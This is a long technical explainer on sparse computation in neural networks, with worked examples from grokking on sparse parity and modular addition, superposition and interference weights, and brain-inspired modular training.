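For weight 1, label · x₁ is x₁·x₂·x₁, which equals x₂ because x₁² = 1, and the expression averages 3/16 over all 32 possible input combinations. For weight 3, label · x₃ is x₁·x₂·x₃, and the average is −1/16. The first step therefore raises weights 1 and 2 and lowers the other three. In general, multiplying the label by a relevant input cancels one of its factors, while multiplying by an irrelevant input adds one, and a majority vote correlates more strongly with products of fewer inputs.

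One neuron can't compute the product, but a layer of neurons can build on this start. Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns the task this way, given particular starting weights and very large batches. Their experiments also succeeded with a batch size of one, which the proof doesn't cover. The difference between the two kinds of gradient shrinks as n and k grow, and detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. Gradient descent finds the sparse answer here, but for n = 50 and k = 3 it needs about 2,500 examples, far more than the 20 that would be enough in principle.

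The finished network can also compute the answer sparsely. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples with n = 40 and k = 3. The network showed grokking: it first fitted its training examples and only much later began to get new ones right. To count the neurons that mattered, the researchers removed those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same. The count fell by orders of magnitude when the network began to generalize. In five runs, the final networks used 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

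Those numbers make sense. Three values of ±1 have eight possible patterns, so eight neurons can compute the parity by recognizing one pattern each, and the paper gives another construction with six. The network learned a sparse solution, but training never found an even sparser one that uses four neurons.

The neurons of the final circuit were mostly inactive while the network was fitting its training examples. Shortly before the network generalized, the weights of these neurons grew rapidly while the weights of the others shrank. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that generalizes poorly and a sparse one that replaces it.

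They attribute the drop in the neuron count to weight decay. Weight decay did not favor the straight wiring over the scrambled one in the tiny network described earlier, but the middle units there were linear. With a ReLU neuron, scaling the incoming weights up and the outgoing weight down by the same factor changes the penalty but not the function. If the incoming weights have length a and the outgoing weight has size b, this rescaling keeps ab fixed, so the penalty a² + b² is smallest when a = b, where it equals 2ab. The penalty is then proportional to the neuron's contribution rather than to its square. Weight decay therefore acts as an L1 penalty on whole neurons. The network can no longer lower the penalty by spreading the same work over many neurons, so this bias of ordinary training happens to favor few.

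### Adding on a circle

The sparse solution to sparse parity is visible in the neurons themselves, but seeing the one for addition modulo 113 also requires a change of coordinates. In modular addition, the task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 50 + 80 = 130 becomes 17.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted the training pairs perfectly. After around 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get the remaining pairs right too, and the researchers then worked out how it did so.

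The network places the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds angles. It does this on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn. Writing w for that angle, the algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply and combine these into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)).
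3. The output weights use those two values to give each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)).
4. The network adds up the scores from all frequencies and picks the candidate with the highest total.

Here is 50 + 80 at frequency 14. The number 50 lies 14 × 50 = 700 steps of 1/113 of a turn around the circle. Leaving out whole turns, that is 22 steps, or 70.1 degrees. The number 80 lies at 1,120 steps, which leaves 103, or 328.1 degrees. Their cosines are 0.341 and 0.849, and their sines 0.940 and −0.528. The second step then gives

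cos(w(a+b)) = 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786

sin(w(a+b)) = 0.940 × 0.849 + 0.341 × (−0.528) = 0.619

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees. The number 17 lies at 14 × 17 = 238 steps, which is two full turns plus 12 steps. Those 12 steps are also 38.2 degrees, so 17 gets a score of 1.

One frequency isn't enough, though. At frequency 14, the number 25 is one step from 17 and scores 0.998, so a little noise could make the network output 25 instead. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the scores are as follows.

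| Candidate | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | Total of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 1.4 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse. Keeping only the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the network contributed mostly noise. They also identified ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing uniformly.

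### Which basis was sparse?

It is only partly right to call the network dense in the neuron basis and sparse in the Fourier basis, which describes a list of numbers as a sum of waves. In the trained network's matrix connecting the 512 neurons to the 113 possible answers, 44 neurons work at frequency 14, and each affects the answers in a wave that rises and falls around the circle. A wave is nonzero almost everywhere, so these neurons have about 5,000 nonzero weights (44 × 113). Described as waves, the same weights take two numbers per neuron, one for the sine and one for the cosine, or 88 in total. The embedding becomes sparse in the same way, with sizeable values at only six frequencies.

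This change of basis applies only to the inputs and outputs, not to the neurons, which were already specialized by frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in activation, so Nanda and colleagues describe the computation as "mostly aligned with the neuron basis". The weights looked dense because the researchers had listed the inputs and outputs by number, which is the obvious choice but doesn't suit this algorithm.

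The change of basis is unlikely to have created this sparsity. A search over rotations can make any single matrix diagonal, as the previous section showed, but the Fourier basis for 113 numbers has 56 frequencies fixed in advance, which leaves nothing to search over. A typical matrix would involve all of them, as this network did earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues measured how concentrated its weights were on a few frequencies, and saw a sharp increase just as it began to generalize. The ablations confirm that the network depends on those frequencies, which makes this very strong evidence for a hidden sparse basis.

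As in sparse parity, the sparse solution took over gradually. The network memorized its training pairs for about 1,400 passes through the data, then built the circular algorithm over the next 8,000 while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only when weight decay then removed the memorized answers. Without weight decay or some other regularization, the networks never generalized.

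The study doesn't provide a general way to find such a basis. The researchers noticed that activations were periodic, and mathematicians have long known that Fourier waves turn modular addition into rotation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studied networks trained on other group operations, calls Fourier transforms "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) makes a similar point about other kinds of modular arithmetic, which are harder to analyze because not all of them have a known algorithm to look for. Bushnaq and colleagues' interaction basis doesn't start from such knowledge, but it didn't remove every irrelevant direction on modular addition. Nanda and colleagues note that their own analysis took a lot of manual work.

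### The same circles, a different algorithm

Finding the right basis isn't enough to tell which algorithm a network runs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used the circles differently. They call the method described above the clock and the other the pizza.

The clock has to multiply sines and cosines of the two inputs, and attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input. The pizza needs only averages and absolute values. It starts with the same two points on the circle but takes the point midway between them, which lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. The midpoint lies on the line through the center at half the summed angle. To get from half the angle to the whole, the network uses the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t.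 A pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, so no multiplication is necessary. The score for a candidate c becomes

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the center, which depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle. For 50 and 80 at frequency 14, this distance is 0.63, so the pizza algorithm would still output 17, but with a weaker signal. If the two numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the center and the signal is nearly zero. Using several circles compensates for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

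Zhong and colleagues also used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. In a network with attention fixed to a constant, they isolated one circle at a time, and the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs, against 75% for the clock formula. As they gradually strengthened attention, the learned algorithm changed sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn clocks.

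In the same experiments, only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy had clearly circular embeddings. The share was 10% with two layers, 12% with three and 6% with four. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for future study. The networks might still be sparse in the Fourier basis, because the test for circularity measures whether each of the first four principal components follows a single wave, and PCA can mix two frequencies that have similar variance. But training produces several kinds of network on this task, including the one that Nanda and colleagues fully explained, and nobody has shown that all of them are equally sparse.

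Architecture also affects how sparse the learned algorithm is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which one-layer MLPs trained on addition modulo n used n/2 frequencies, rounded down. For n = 113 that would be all 56, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. So a network can solve the task with waves without being sparse in the Fourier basis as a whole. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025), however, reports that recurrent networks, which process their inputs one after another, learn sparse frequencies.

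*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses experiments and theory on two-layer networks to explain why training selects particular waves. It attributes the choice to a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which the random starting weights already contain some favorable components and training amplifies them. If so, the frequencies a network ends up with depend partly on its random starting weights, much as the time a parity network needed depended mainly on its starting weights in Barak and colleagues' experiments.

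### Neurons that are mostly silent

Large models trained on real data also develop sparse activations without being trained for it. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) measured what share of the neurons in the MLP layers of transformers were active on each input. The average was 3.0% in the language model T5-Base, or about 90 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer, and 6.3% in the image model ViT-B16. Before training, about half of the neurons in T5-Base are active, as expected when random weights produce positive and negative sums equally often.

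Every neuron in the first layer of T5-Base was active on some of the text, so dead neurons don't explain the low share of active neurons. About 93% of the neurons in that layer were active less than a tenth of the time. Larger models had a smaller percentage of active neurons. Widening a layer also lowered this percentage, but it raised the number of neurons active on each input.

This sparsity is not clear evidence that large models compute sparsely, with each neuron responding only to the few inputs it recognizes, because it also appears when there is nothing to recognize. When Li and colleagues trained the image model on random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. Activations were also sparse when they replaced the pictures with random pixels, and when they supplied an endless stream of random pictures and labels so that the model never saw the same pair twice.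 They suspect that the training process causes the sparsity, and show in a simplified model that the first gradient steps push activations down.

Activation sparsity alone is therefore weak evidence of a sparse algorithm. Interactions can also be dense when activations are sparse, as in the competing wiring. If 90 neurons are active in one layer and 90 in the next, there can be 8,100 connections between them.

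T5 belongs to an older generation of models. T5-Base used ReLU, which outputs exact zeros, so the active neurons were easy to count. The image model normally used a smoother function, and the researchers switched it to ReLU to make counting possible. Most current language models use gated layers, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth function such as SiLU or GELU, and multiplies the result by the other. SiLU turns −3 into about −0.14, where ReLU would give zero. If any nonzero output still counts as active, almost every neuron in a gated layer is active all the time.

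*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that modern LLMs develop effective sparsity without any constraint, meaning that many of their activations matter very little. But the share of neurons counted as active depends on the cutoff chosen for treating an activation as zero. The paper also notes that most earlier studies looked at particular forms of activation sparsity, and that the field lacked a systematic picture for modern models. Engineers who want exact zeros have to impose them, as *Spark Transformer* (2025) does by keeping only the k largest activations in each MLP layer and setting the others to zero.

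### What carries over to language models

Gradient descent can turn an ordinary dense network into one that runs a sparse algorithm, without an L1 penalty, pruning or a limit on connections. It has done so on parity and modular addition.

It is much harder to say how often this happens. Both tasks have a short exact solution, and the researchers chose them partly for that reason. The parity label depends on three inputs by design, and modular addition has a symmetry that Fourier waves fit perfectly. The networks also trained repeatedly on small datasets, and weight decay kept acting on their weights long after they had fitted the examples. Language, by contrast, has no known formula, and a language model must handle an enormous number of loosely related patterns, many of which may have no compact description.

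Evidence is also easier to collect when the computation is sparse. Nanda and colleagues could verify their explanation because it involved only five frequencies. If another network solved its task with a thousand small contributions that all mattered, researchers might never explain it, so it would not appear in the literature as an example of dense computation. Some networks do go unexplained, including most of those in Zhong and colleagues' experiments.

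Finally, both toy networks had more neurons than they needed. The parity network needed 6 or 8 of its 1,000, and the addition network had enough to use dozens for each of its five frequencies. A language model probably has more things to represent than it has neurons. If so, even a sparse algorithm can't have separate neurons for each of its parts.

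## Can a dense network hold a sparse computation larger than itself?

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Superposition lets a layer represent more features than it has dimensions, as long as few of them are active at once. This may explain how a network can run a sparse algorithm that would otherwise need more neurons than the network has.

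### Five features in two dimensions

A layer with two dimensions can give each of five features its own direction in the plane. The directions are vectors of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so neighbors are 72 degrees apart. The layer stores the active features by adding their directions. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of that sum with the feature's direction.

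If only feature 1 is active, its readout is 1. The other four readouts should be 0, but those of its two neighbors are cos 72° = 0.31 and the remaining two are cos 144° = −0.81. These false readouts are interference. A bias of −0.31 cancels the positive ones, and a ReLU removes the negative ones. That leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and 0 for the others, and multiplying by 1.45 restores feature 1 to 1.

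With two active features, the result depends on which two they are.

| Active features | Readings of features 1 to 5 | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When features 1 and 2, which are neighbors, are active together, both appear in the output. When features 1 and 3 are active together, neither appears, and the output shows feature 2 instead, although it is absent. A better bias would not fix this, because directions 1 and 3 add up to direction 2 at 62% of its length. If features can vary in strength, no method of reading could distinguish the pair from a weak feature 2.

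How much this matters depends on how rare the features are. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 10% of the inputs with any active feature have two or more. If each is active half the time, 84% do.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works out the trade-off for two yes-or-no features stored in one dimension. If they point in opposite directions, a ReLU recovers both correctly unless both are active. When each is active with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature and ignoring the other gives an error of p, so sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below 1/2. This result depends on the ReLU, because a purely linear readout never explains more than half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

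### Training packs in rare features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that ordinary training finds these arrangements. They trained a network to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list using a bias and a ReLU. They generated the features themselves, so they knew the right answer.

In one experiment, the network had 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network gave the five most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it began to store more than five, first in opposite pairs and then in more complicated shapes. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five. When a network had two dimensions and five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the features' directions formed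 a regular pentagon. The network also learned a slightly negative bias and made the directions a little longer to compensate.

The network switched abruptly between arrangements. With 400 equal features and 30 dimensions, it used half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity, because pairing features in opposite directions worked so well. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat geometry is partly specific to their toy model. They could also remove superposition by penalizing the absolute values of the activations, but this raised the loss.

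From these results they proposed that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The larger network would have one neuron for each feature and no interference. If they are right, a dense network can contain a sparse computation without anyone training for sparsity, and constraints would at most make that computation easier to see. But a network that reconstructs its input only stores features, and simulating a larger network also requires computing new ones.

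### Computing more functions than there are neurons

Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Computing |x| exactly takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive x and one for negative x, so 100 features would need 200. When the features were rarely nonzero, the network shared neurons between them.

They traced part of the method. One neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and writes to A's output with weight 1/2 and to B's output with weight 2. When A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, so A's output correctly gets 1 but B's output wrongly gets 4. When B is −1, the activation is 1/2, so B's output correctly gets 1 and A's output wrongly gets only 0.25. Nearly all the interference is therefore in B's output. A second neuron strongly suppresses B's output when A interferes with it, and the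 output ReLU removes the resulting negative value.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues asked how far such sharing can go. Their basic task is to compute the AND of every pair of m yes-or-no inputs, only a few of which are on. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair to compute ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 inputs, that takes 499,500 neurons.

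Their solution connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron is active when at least two of its inputs are on. They read the AND of two inputs by averaging all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each connects to any given input with probability 1/10. About 100 neurons then connect to both members of a given pair. If exactly three inputs are on, the average readings are:

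- 1.1 for a pair with both inputs on
- 0.2 for a pair with one input on
- 0.03 for a pair with neither on

A cutoff of 0.5 gives the right answer for nearly every pair, with about 50 pairs per neuron. But if 30 inputs are on, even a pair with neither input on gives a readout of about 2, so the method fails.

Stacking such layers is harder because each layer's errors feed into the next. Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with layers that reduce these errors. They argue that a network of width d can then imitate a many-layered sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5. For d = 10,000, that is a width of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

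### Why computing costs more than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower limit on network size by counting. Suppose a network must be able to compute any ordered list of 10,000 ANDs chosen from the pairs of 1,000 inputs. Different lists require different weights, and specifying a list takes about 189,000 bits. If each weight holds 8 bits and the network has a single square weight matrix, the matrix must be at least 154 by 154. A network with one neuron per AND would need 10,000 neurons, so 154 may be enough for the same work, though 100 would be too few.

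In general, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n new features, but they can store a number that grows exponentially with n. The limit on computation holds even if the network is wrong on a fixed share of inputs below one half. Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to this limit, and they conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of how many features a network computes.

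The results make different assumptions, and the widths below leave out constants.

| Task | Sparsity and error | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Store m features | Fixed number active, small error | log m |
| AND of every pair of m separate inputs (Hänni and colleagues) | Fixed number active, error below ε | log⁸ m / ε² |
| The same with the inputs in superposition | The same | √m / ε², times logarithmic factors |
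| Logical circuit of width m with many layers | At most s active at every stage, fails on a negligible share of inputs | m^(2/3) · s², times logarithmic factors |
| Any chosen list of m′ ANDs, inputs and outputs in superposition (Adler and Shavit) | At most 2 active, no errors after rounding | Between √(m′ log m′) and √m′ · log m′ |

The second row is consistent with Adler and Shavit's limit, which applies to an architecture that must handle any list of ANDs. "Every pair" is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify a list.

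These formulas describe how the required width grows, not how many neurons a real layer needs. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million inputs, even before dividing by ε². One neuron per pair would take 500 billion, so much of the advantage disappears. Adler and Shavit's construction also needs many more neurons as more inputs are active. For v active inputs, its width grows by a factor of about v · 2^v · log m, and v · 2^v is 10,240 for v = 10.

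Later work has tried to fit whole small networks, rather than single ANDs, into one large network. The first attempt miscalculated the error for several layers, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrected it. In its construction, each small network uses only a small fraction of the large network's neurons, and most of the error comes from active circuits leaking into circuits that should be off. *Rotations in Superposition* continues this work. It gives each small circuit a signal that indicates whether the circuit is on, spreads that signal over many neurons, and never lets two circuits share more than one neuron.

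### Does training find such solutions?

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may never find them. The best-known trained example turned out doubtful. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions, one for each of 100 rarely active inputs. Its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be computing in superposition.

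*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traced the gain to a noisy residual stream in the setup, which mixed the inputs slightly. The task therefore amounted to computing the ReLU functions plus a small linear mixture of all the inputs, and the network did better by fitting the mixture. The gain grew with the size of the mixture and disappeared when the researchers removed the mixture.

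As Shi and colleagues recount, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixture and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network still computed half of the functions and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors much more weight, it computed all 100 approximately, though its outputs were too small, at about 81% of the correct slope. Each function used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 functions. When the researchers moved one function's activation pattern to another function's neurons, the network produced the second function's output in every pair they tried. This is good evidence that training can find computation in superposition, although people don't normally train networks with a fourth-power loss.

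Other tasks give mixed results. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks with few neurons on the all-pairs AND task, and the networks learned dense circuits. In *Computation in Superposition*, a network trained to recognize valid pairs of first and last names partly used the same mechanism as a network built by hand. Adler and colleagues found that small trained networks used one of Adler and Shavit's mechanisms, in which the two inputs of an AND feed a group of neurons assigned to that AND.

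A feature can be readable from a network's activations even if the network didn't compute it for a purpose. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of input features readable, given suitable reading directions. So someone who finds a feature for "French and legal text" in a real model's activations may have found something the model never uses.

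### Interference weights

Even if researchers knew every feature's direction, the connections between features could still look dense. Suppose the sparse computation in the pentagon example just copies each feature to its own output, which needs five connections. Multiplying the directions for writing by the directions for reading gives the weight from each feature to each output, and all 25 of these weights are nonzero. The five intended connections have a weight of 1. The other 20 weights, ten of 0.31 and ten of −0.81, exist only because the directions overlap.

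Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights and describe them as essentially noise that the network lacks the capacity to avoid. In the pentagon, we could remove them by dropping every weight smaller than 0.9. In a harder toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a random sparse circuit to imitate, the real weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff separated them.

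A better test is to remove a weight and see whether the loss rises, but testing every weight this way would take too much computation, because a dictionary of 10 million features has 100 trillion possible connections between one layer's features and the next's. Olah and colleagues think interference weights may be the main obstacle to describing a whole model's circuits, as opposed to its behavior on one example, though they call their results very preliminary.

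*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* looks for interference weights in a real transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder and calculated the direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in all. For the token "IN", the strongest direct connection to an output favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

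Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, so the researchers ranked connections by how much they changed the model's predictions rather than by size. Removing the least effective 70% raised the prediction loss, measured in nats, by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. So most of the connections hardly matter, as the superposition picture predicts.

The remaining 15 percent of the 331 million connections is still about 50 million, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis leads us to expect a sparse network larger than the dense one. But these connections all come from a few million numbers in the model and its transcoder, so they can't be 50 million independent things that the model learned. The researchers suspect that a better basis would need fewer connections.

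### Too many features, or a rotated basis?

If superposition is right, no rotation or other ordinary basis can show the whole sparse computation, because there are more features than a basis has axes. The pentagon's five features, for example, lie in a plane, which has only two axes. Showing every feature separately takes an overcomplete dictionary, such as the ones sparse autoencoders learn. Bushnaq and colleagues' Local Interaction Basis isn't overcomplete, so it would have to miss or merge some features.

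A rival view is that the features fit into an ordinary basis that isn't aligned with the neurons, as in the earlier example of axes turned by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to several features, but the features don't interfere because they are perpendicular.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are therefore not evidence for one view over the other. Shi and colleagues note that such neurons also appear in toy networks with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much rotation and superposition each contribute in a trained model.

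In principle, we could detect superposition by counting the features a layer uses. A layer with 1,000 dimensions that uses 5,000 separately varying features must be in superposition. But researchers choose the size of a learned dictionary, so the number of directions in it is weak evidence of how many features the layer uses. The random-layer result also shows that the model may not use every feature we can read from it. A convincing count would require changing individual features and checking that each change has its own effect on the model's behavior.

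The case for superposition is already strong at a language model's input and output. The tiny transformer passes 4,096 different tokens through 256 dimensions, so if each token counts as a feature, their directions must overlap. Shi and colleagues also describe an analysis of open language models in which the loss fell with width to the power 0.91, close to the power of 1 that a toy theory of superposition predicts. That analysis covered only the matrix that produces the output, so it provides little evidence about more abstract features in the middle layers.

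Harmful interference is stronger evidence of superposition, because a network with a dimension for every feature could avoid it without losing anything. The connection from "IN" to "utions" would be hard to explain in such a network. If superposition causes the interference, it should also disappear as a layer gets wider, and it does in toy models. Shi and colleagues report an experiment on small classifiers in which attacks exploited the overlap between the directions for different classes. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attacks failed. A similar test on the middle layers of a language model would need known features, which researchers might get by training a dense model to imitate a sparse one.

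In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, features that tended to occur together got nearly perpendicular directions, even when the network as a whole was in superposition. On a narrow set of inputs, such a network would look as if an ordinary basis were enough, so evidence from a single task can be misleading. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which seems to favor an ordinary basis, and even the neuron basis. But a small circuit for one kind of sentence is compatible with both superposition and an ordinary basis, and only tests on a wide range of text can distinguish them.

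## What does a preference for short connections add?

Superposition or an unhelpful basis can hide the sparse structure of an ordinary network. Some researchers avoid having to search for it by training networks whose structure is visible in a drawing. They took the idea from the brain, which mostly connects cells that are close together because long nerve fibers use more energy, take up space and delay signals. Liu and colleagues imitated this with the penalty on connection length described earlier, and called the method brain-inspired modular training (BIMT).

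### How the method works

BIMT first gives every neuron a position. The layers lie on parallel lines a distance y* apart, and the neurons of each layer are evenly spaced over a width A. A connection between neurons at positions x₁ and x₂ in neighboring layers has the length

d = |x₁ − x₂| + y*

Training then minimizes

prediction error + λ · (sum of d·|w| over all weights + y* · sum of |b| over all biases)

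A bias b is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If A is zero, every connection has length y*, so the formula reduces to the standard L1 penalty multiplied by y*.

The tiny three-input network from the first section shows the difference. Its units are at positions 1, 2 and 3, and y* is 1.

| Wiring | Plain L1 | Penalty with length |
|---|---|---|
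| Straight | 6 | 6 |
| Crossed | 6 | 14 |
| Scrambled | 10 | 20.7 |

As before, only the length term can tell the straight wiring from the crossed one.

The last part of BIMT is swapping neurons. Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections, because shortening one may require taking apart a working part of the network and rebuilding it elsewhere. So every 200 steps, BIMT takes the neurons with the largest total weights and swaps each with the neuron in the same layer that gives the largest reduction in the penalty. Each neuron keeps its connections when it moves, so the network's output doesn't change. In the crossed wiring, two swaps of middle units lower the penalty from 14 to 10 and then to 6.

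### What it found on small tasks

Liu and colleagues trained networks on formulas with a known structure. When one output depended only on inputs 1 and 3 and the other only on inputs 2 and 4, the network split into two separate halves. Another network, trained to compute √((x₁−x₂)² + (x₃−x₄)²), had a single active neuron in its third layer, and that neuron's activation closely tracked the sum under the root.

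So few weights mattered that the researchers could write parts of these networks as short formulas. One formula, −1.33x + 1.84·SiLU(1.53x), approximates x² between −1 and 1. It gives 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = −1, while the correct value at both points is 1.

The network trained on addition modulo 59 formed a tree with three groups of neurons. Two groups arranged the numbers in a circle and the third in a bow tie. Removing one group cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the group. This result fits better with the adding of scores that Nanda and colleagues found than with the majority voting that Liu and colleagues compare it to, because a majority vote among three should survive the loss of one voter.

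The circles also lined up with individual neurons, so the researchers didn't need PCA to find them. They think this is probably because the penalty also applies to the embeddings. If so, the L1 part of the penalty caused the alignment, and the preference for short connections contributed little.

A third task was to combine reorderings of four objects. Nine embedding neurons were active, which matches the number of entries in the 3 × 3 matrices that can represent such reorderings. However, no linear transformation of those matrices reproduced the embeddings.

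For images of handwritten digits, the researchers placed the neurons in three dimensions to preserve the pixels' layout. The network dropped the pixels near the edge, which are always blank, and classified 98.2% of test images correctly, compared with 98.5% for a network without a penalty.

These are all toy problems, and the drawings are sensitive to the starting weights. Changing those weights by about a millionth noticeably changed the connections near the output, although the overall tree shape survived. The method is also awkward to apply to transformers. All layers share the residual stream, so they must all use the same order of coordinates, and the researchers removed LayerNorm because it works against sparsity.

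### Is it more than a neat drawing?

A preference for short connections matters only if it leads training to different weights. Reordering neurons doesn't change what a network computes, so we could shorten the connections in any trained network by rearranging its neurons. A drawing of the network would then be clearer, but we would learn nothing new about the computation.

In principle, a preference for short connections can favor separate blocks where plain L1 does not. Suppose four inputs feed four outputs through eight weights of size 1, two per input. In one design, inputs 1 and 2 each feed outputs 1 and 2, and inputs 3 and 4 each feed outputs 3 and 4. These two blocks cover 4 steps sideways in total. In the other design, each input feeds the output with the same number and the next one, with input 4 wrapping around to output 1. These connections form a single ring, which covers at least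 6 steps however we order the units. The L1 penalty is the same for both designs, but a length penalty is lower for the two blocks.

To find out whether this happens in practice, we need measures that ignore layout. One is Newman modularity, which compares the share of connections that fall within groups of neurons with the share expected by chance. Liu and colleagues report these averages over five training runs:

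| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root formula | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Modular addition | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Reorderings of four objects | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Rearranging neurons can't change these numbers, so BIMT must have produced different weights. But the cause may be the strength of the penalty rather than its dependence on length. In the formula tasks, the layers are 0.1 apart and 2 wide, so a connection between random positions is about 0.77 long on average. Setting A to zero without raising λ would make the penalty nearly eight times weaker. On the root formula, BIMT's loss was about seven times that of L1, as we would expect if BIMT's penalty were simply stronger.

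The results of a pruning test agree with the modularity scores and have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues trained five networks on one small regression problem, then removed the smallest weights first. The two networks with a length penalty, one with swaps and one without, had the lowest loss for a given number of remaining weights. The length penalty therefore seems to have helped more than swapping, as the reordering argument predicts.

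*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested the method independently on handwritten digits. To look for a circuit that detects closed loops, the study gave the network a 3, replaced one activation at a time with its value for an 8, and kept the neurons that moved the output closest to the output for the 8. A second search, for straight lines, used 4s and 9s. The error below is the average gap between the circuit's output scores and the whole network's.

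| Training | Error, loops | Error, lines | Circuit sparsity, loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% |
| L1 | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 96.3% |
| Length penalty, no swaps | 1.80 | 1.47 | 98.2% |
| BIMT | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% |

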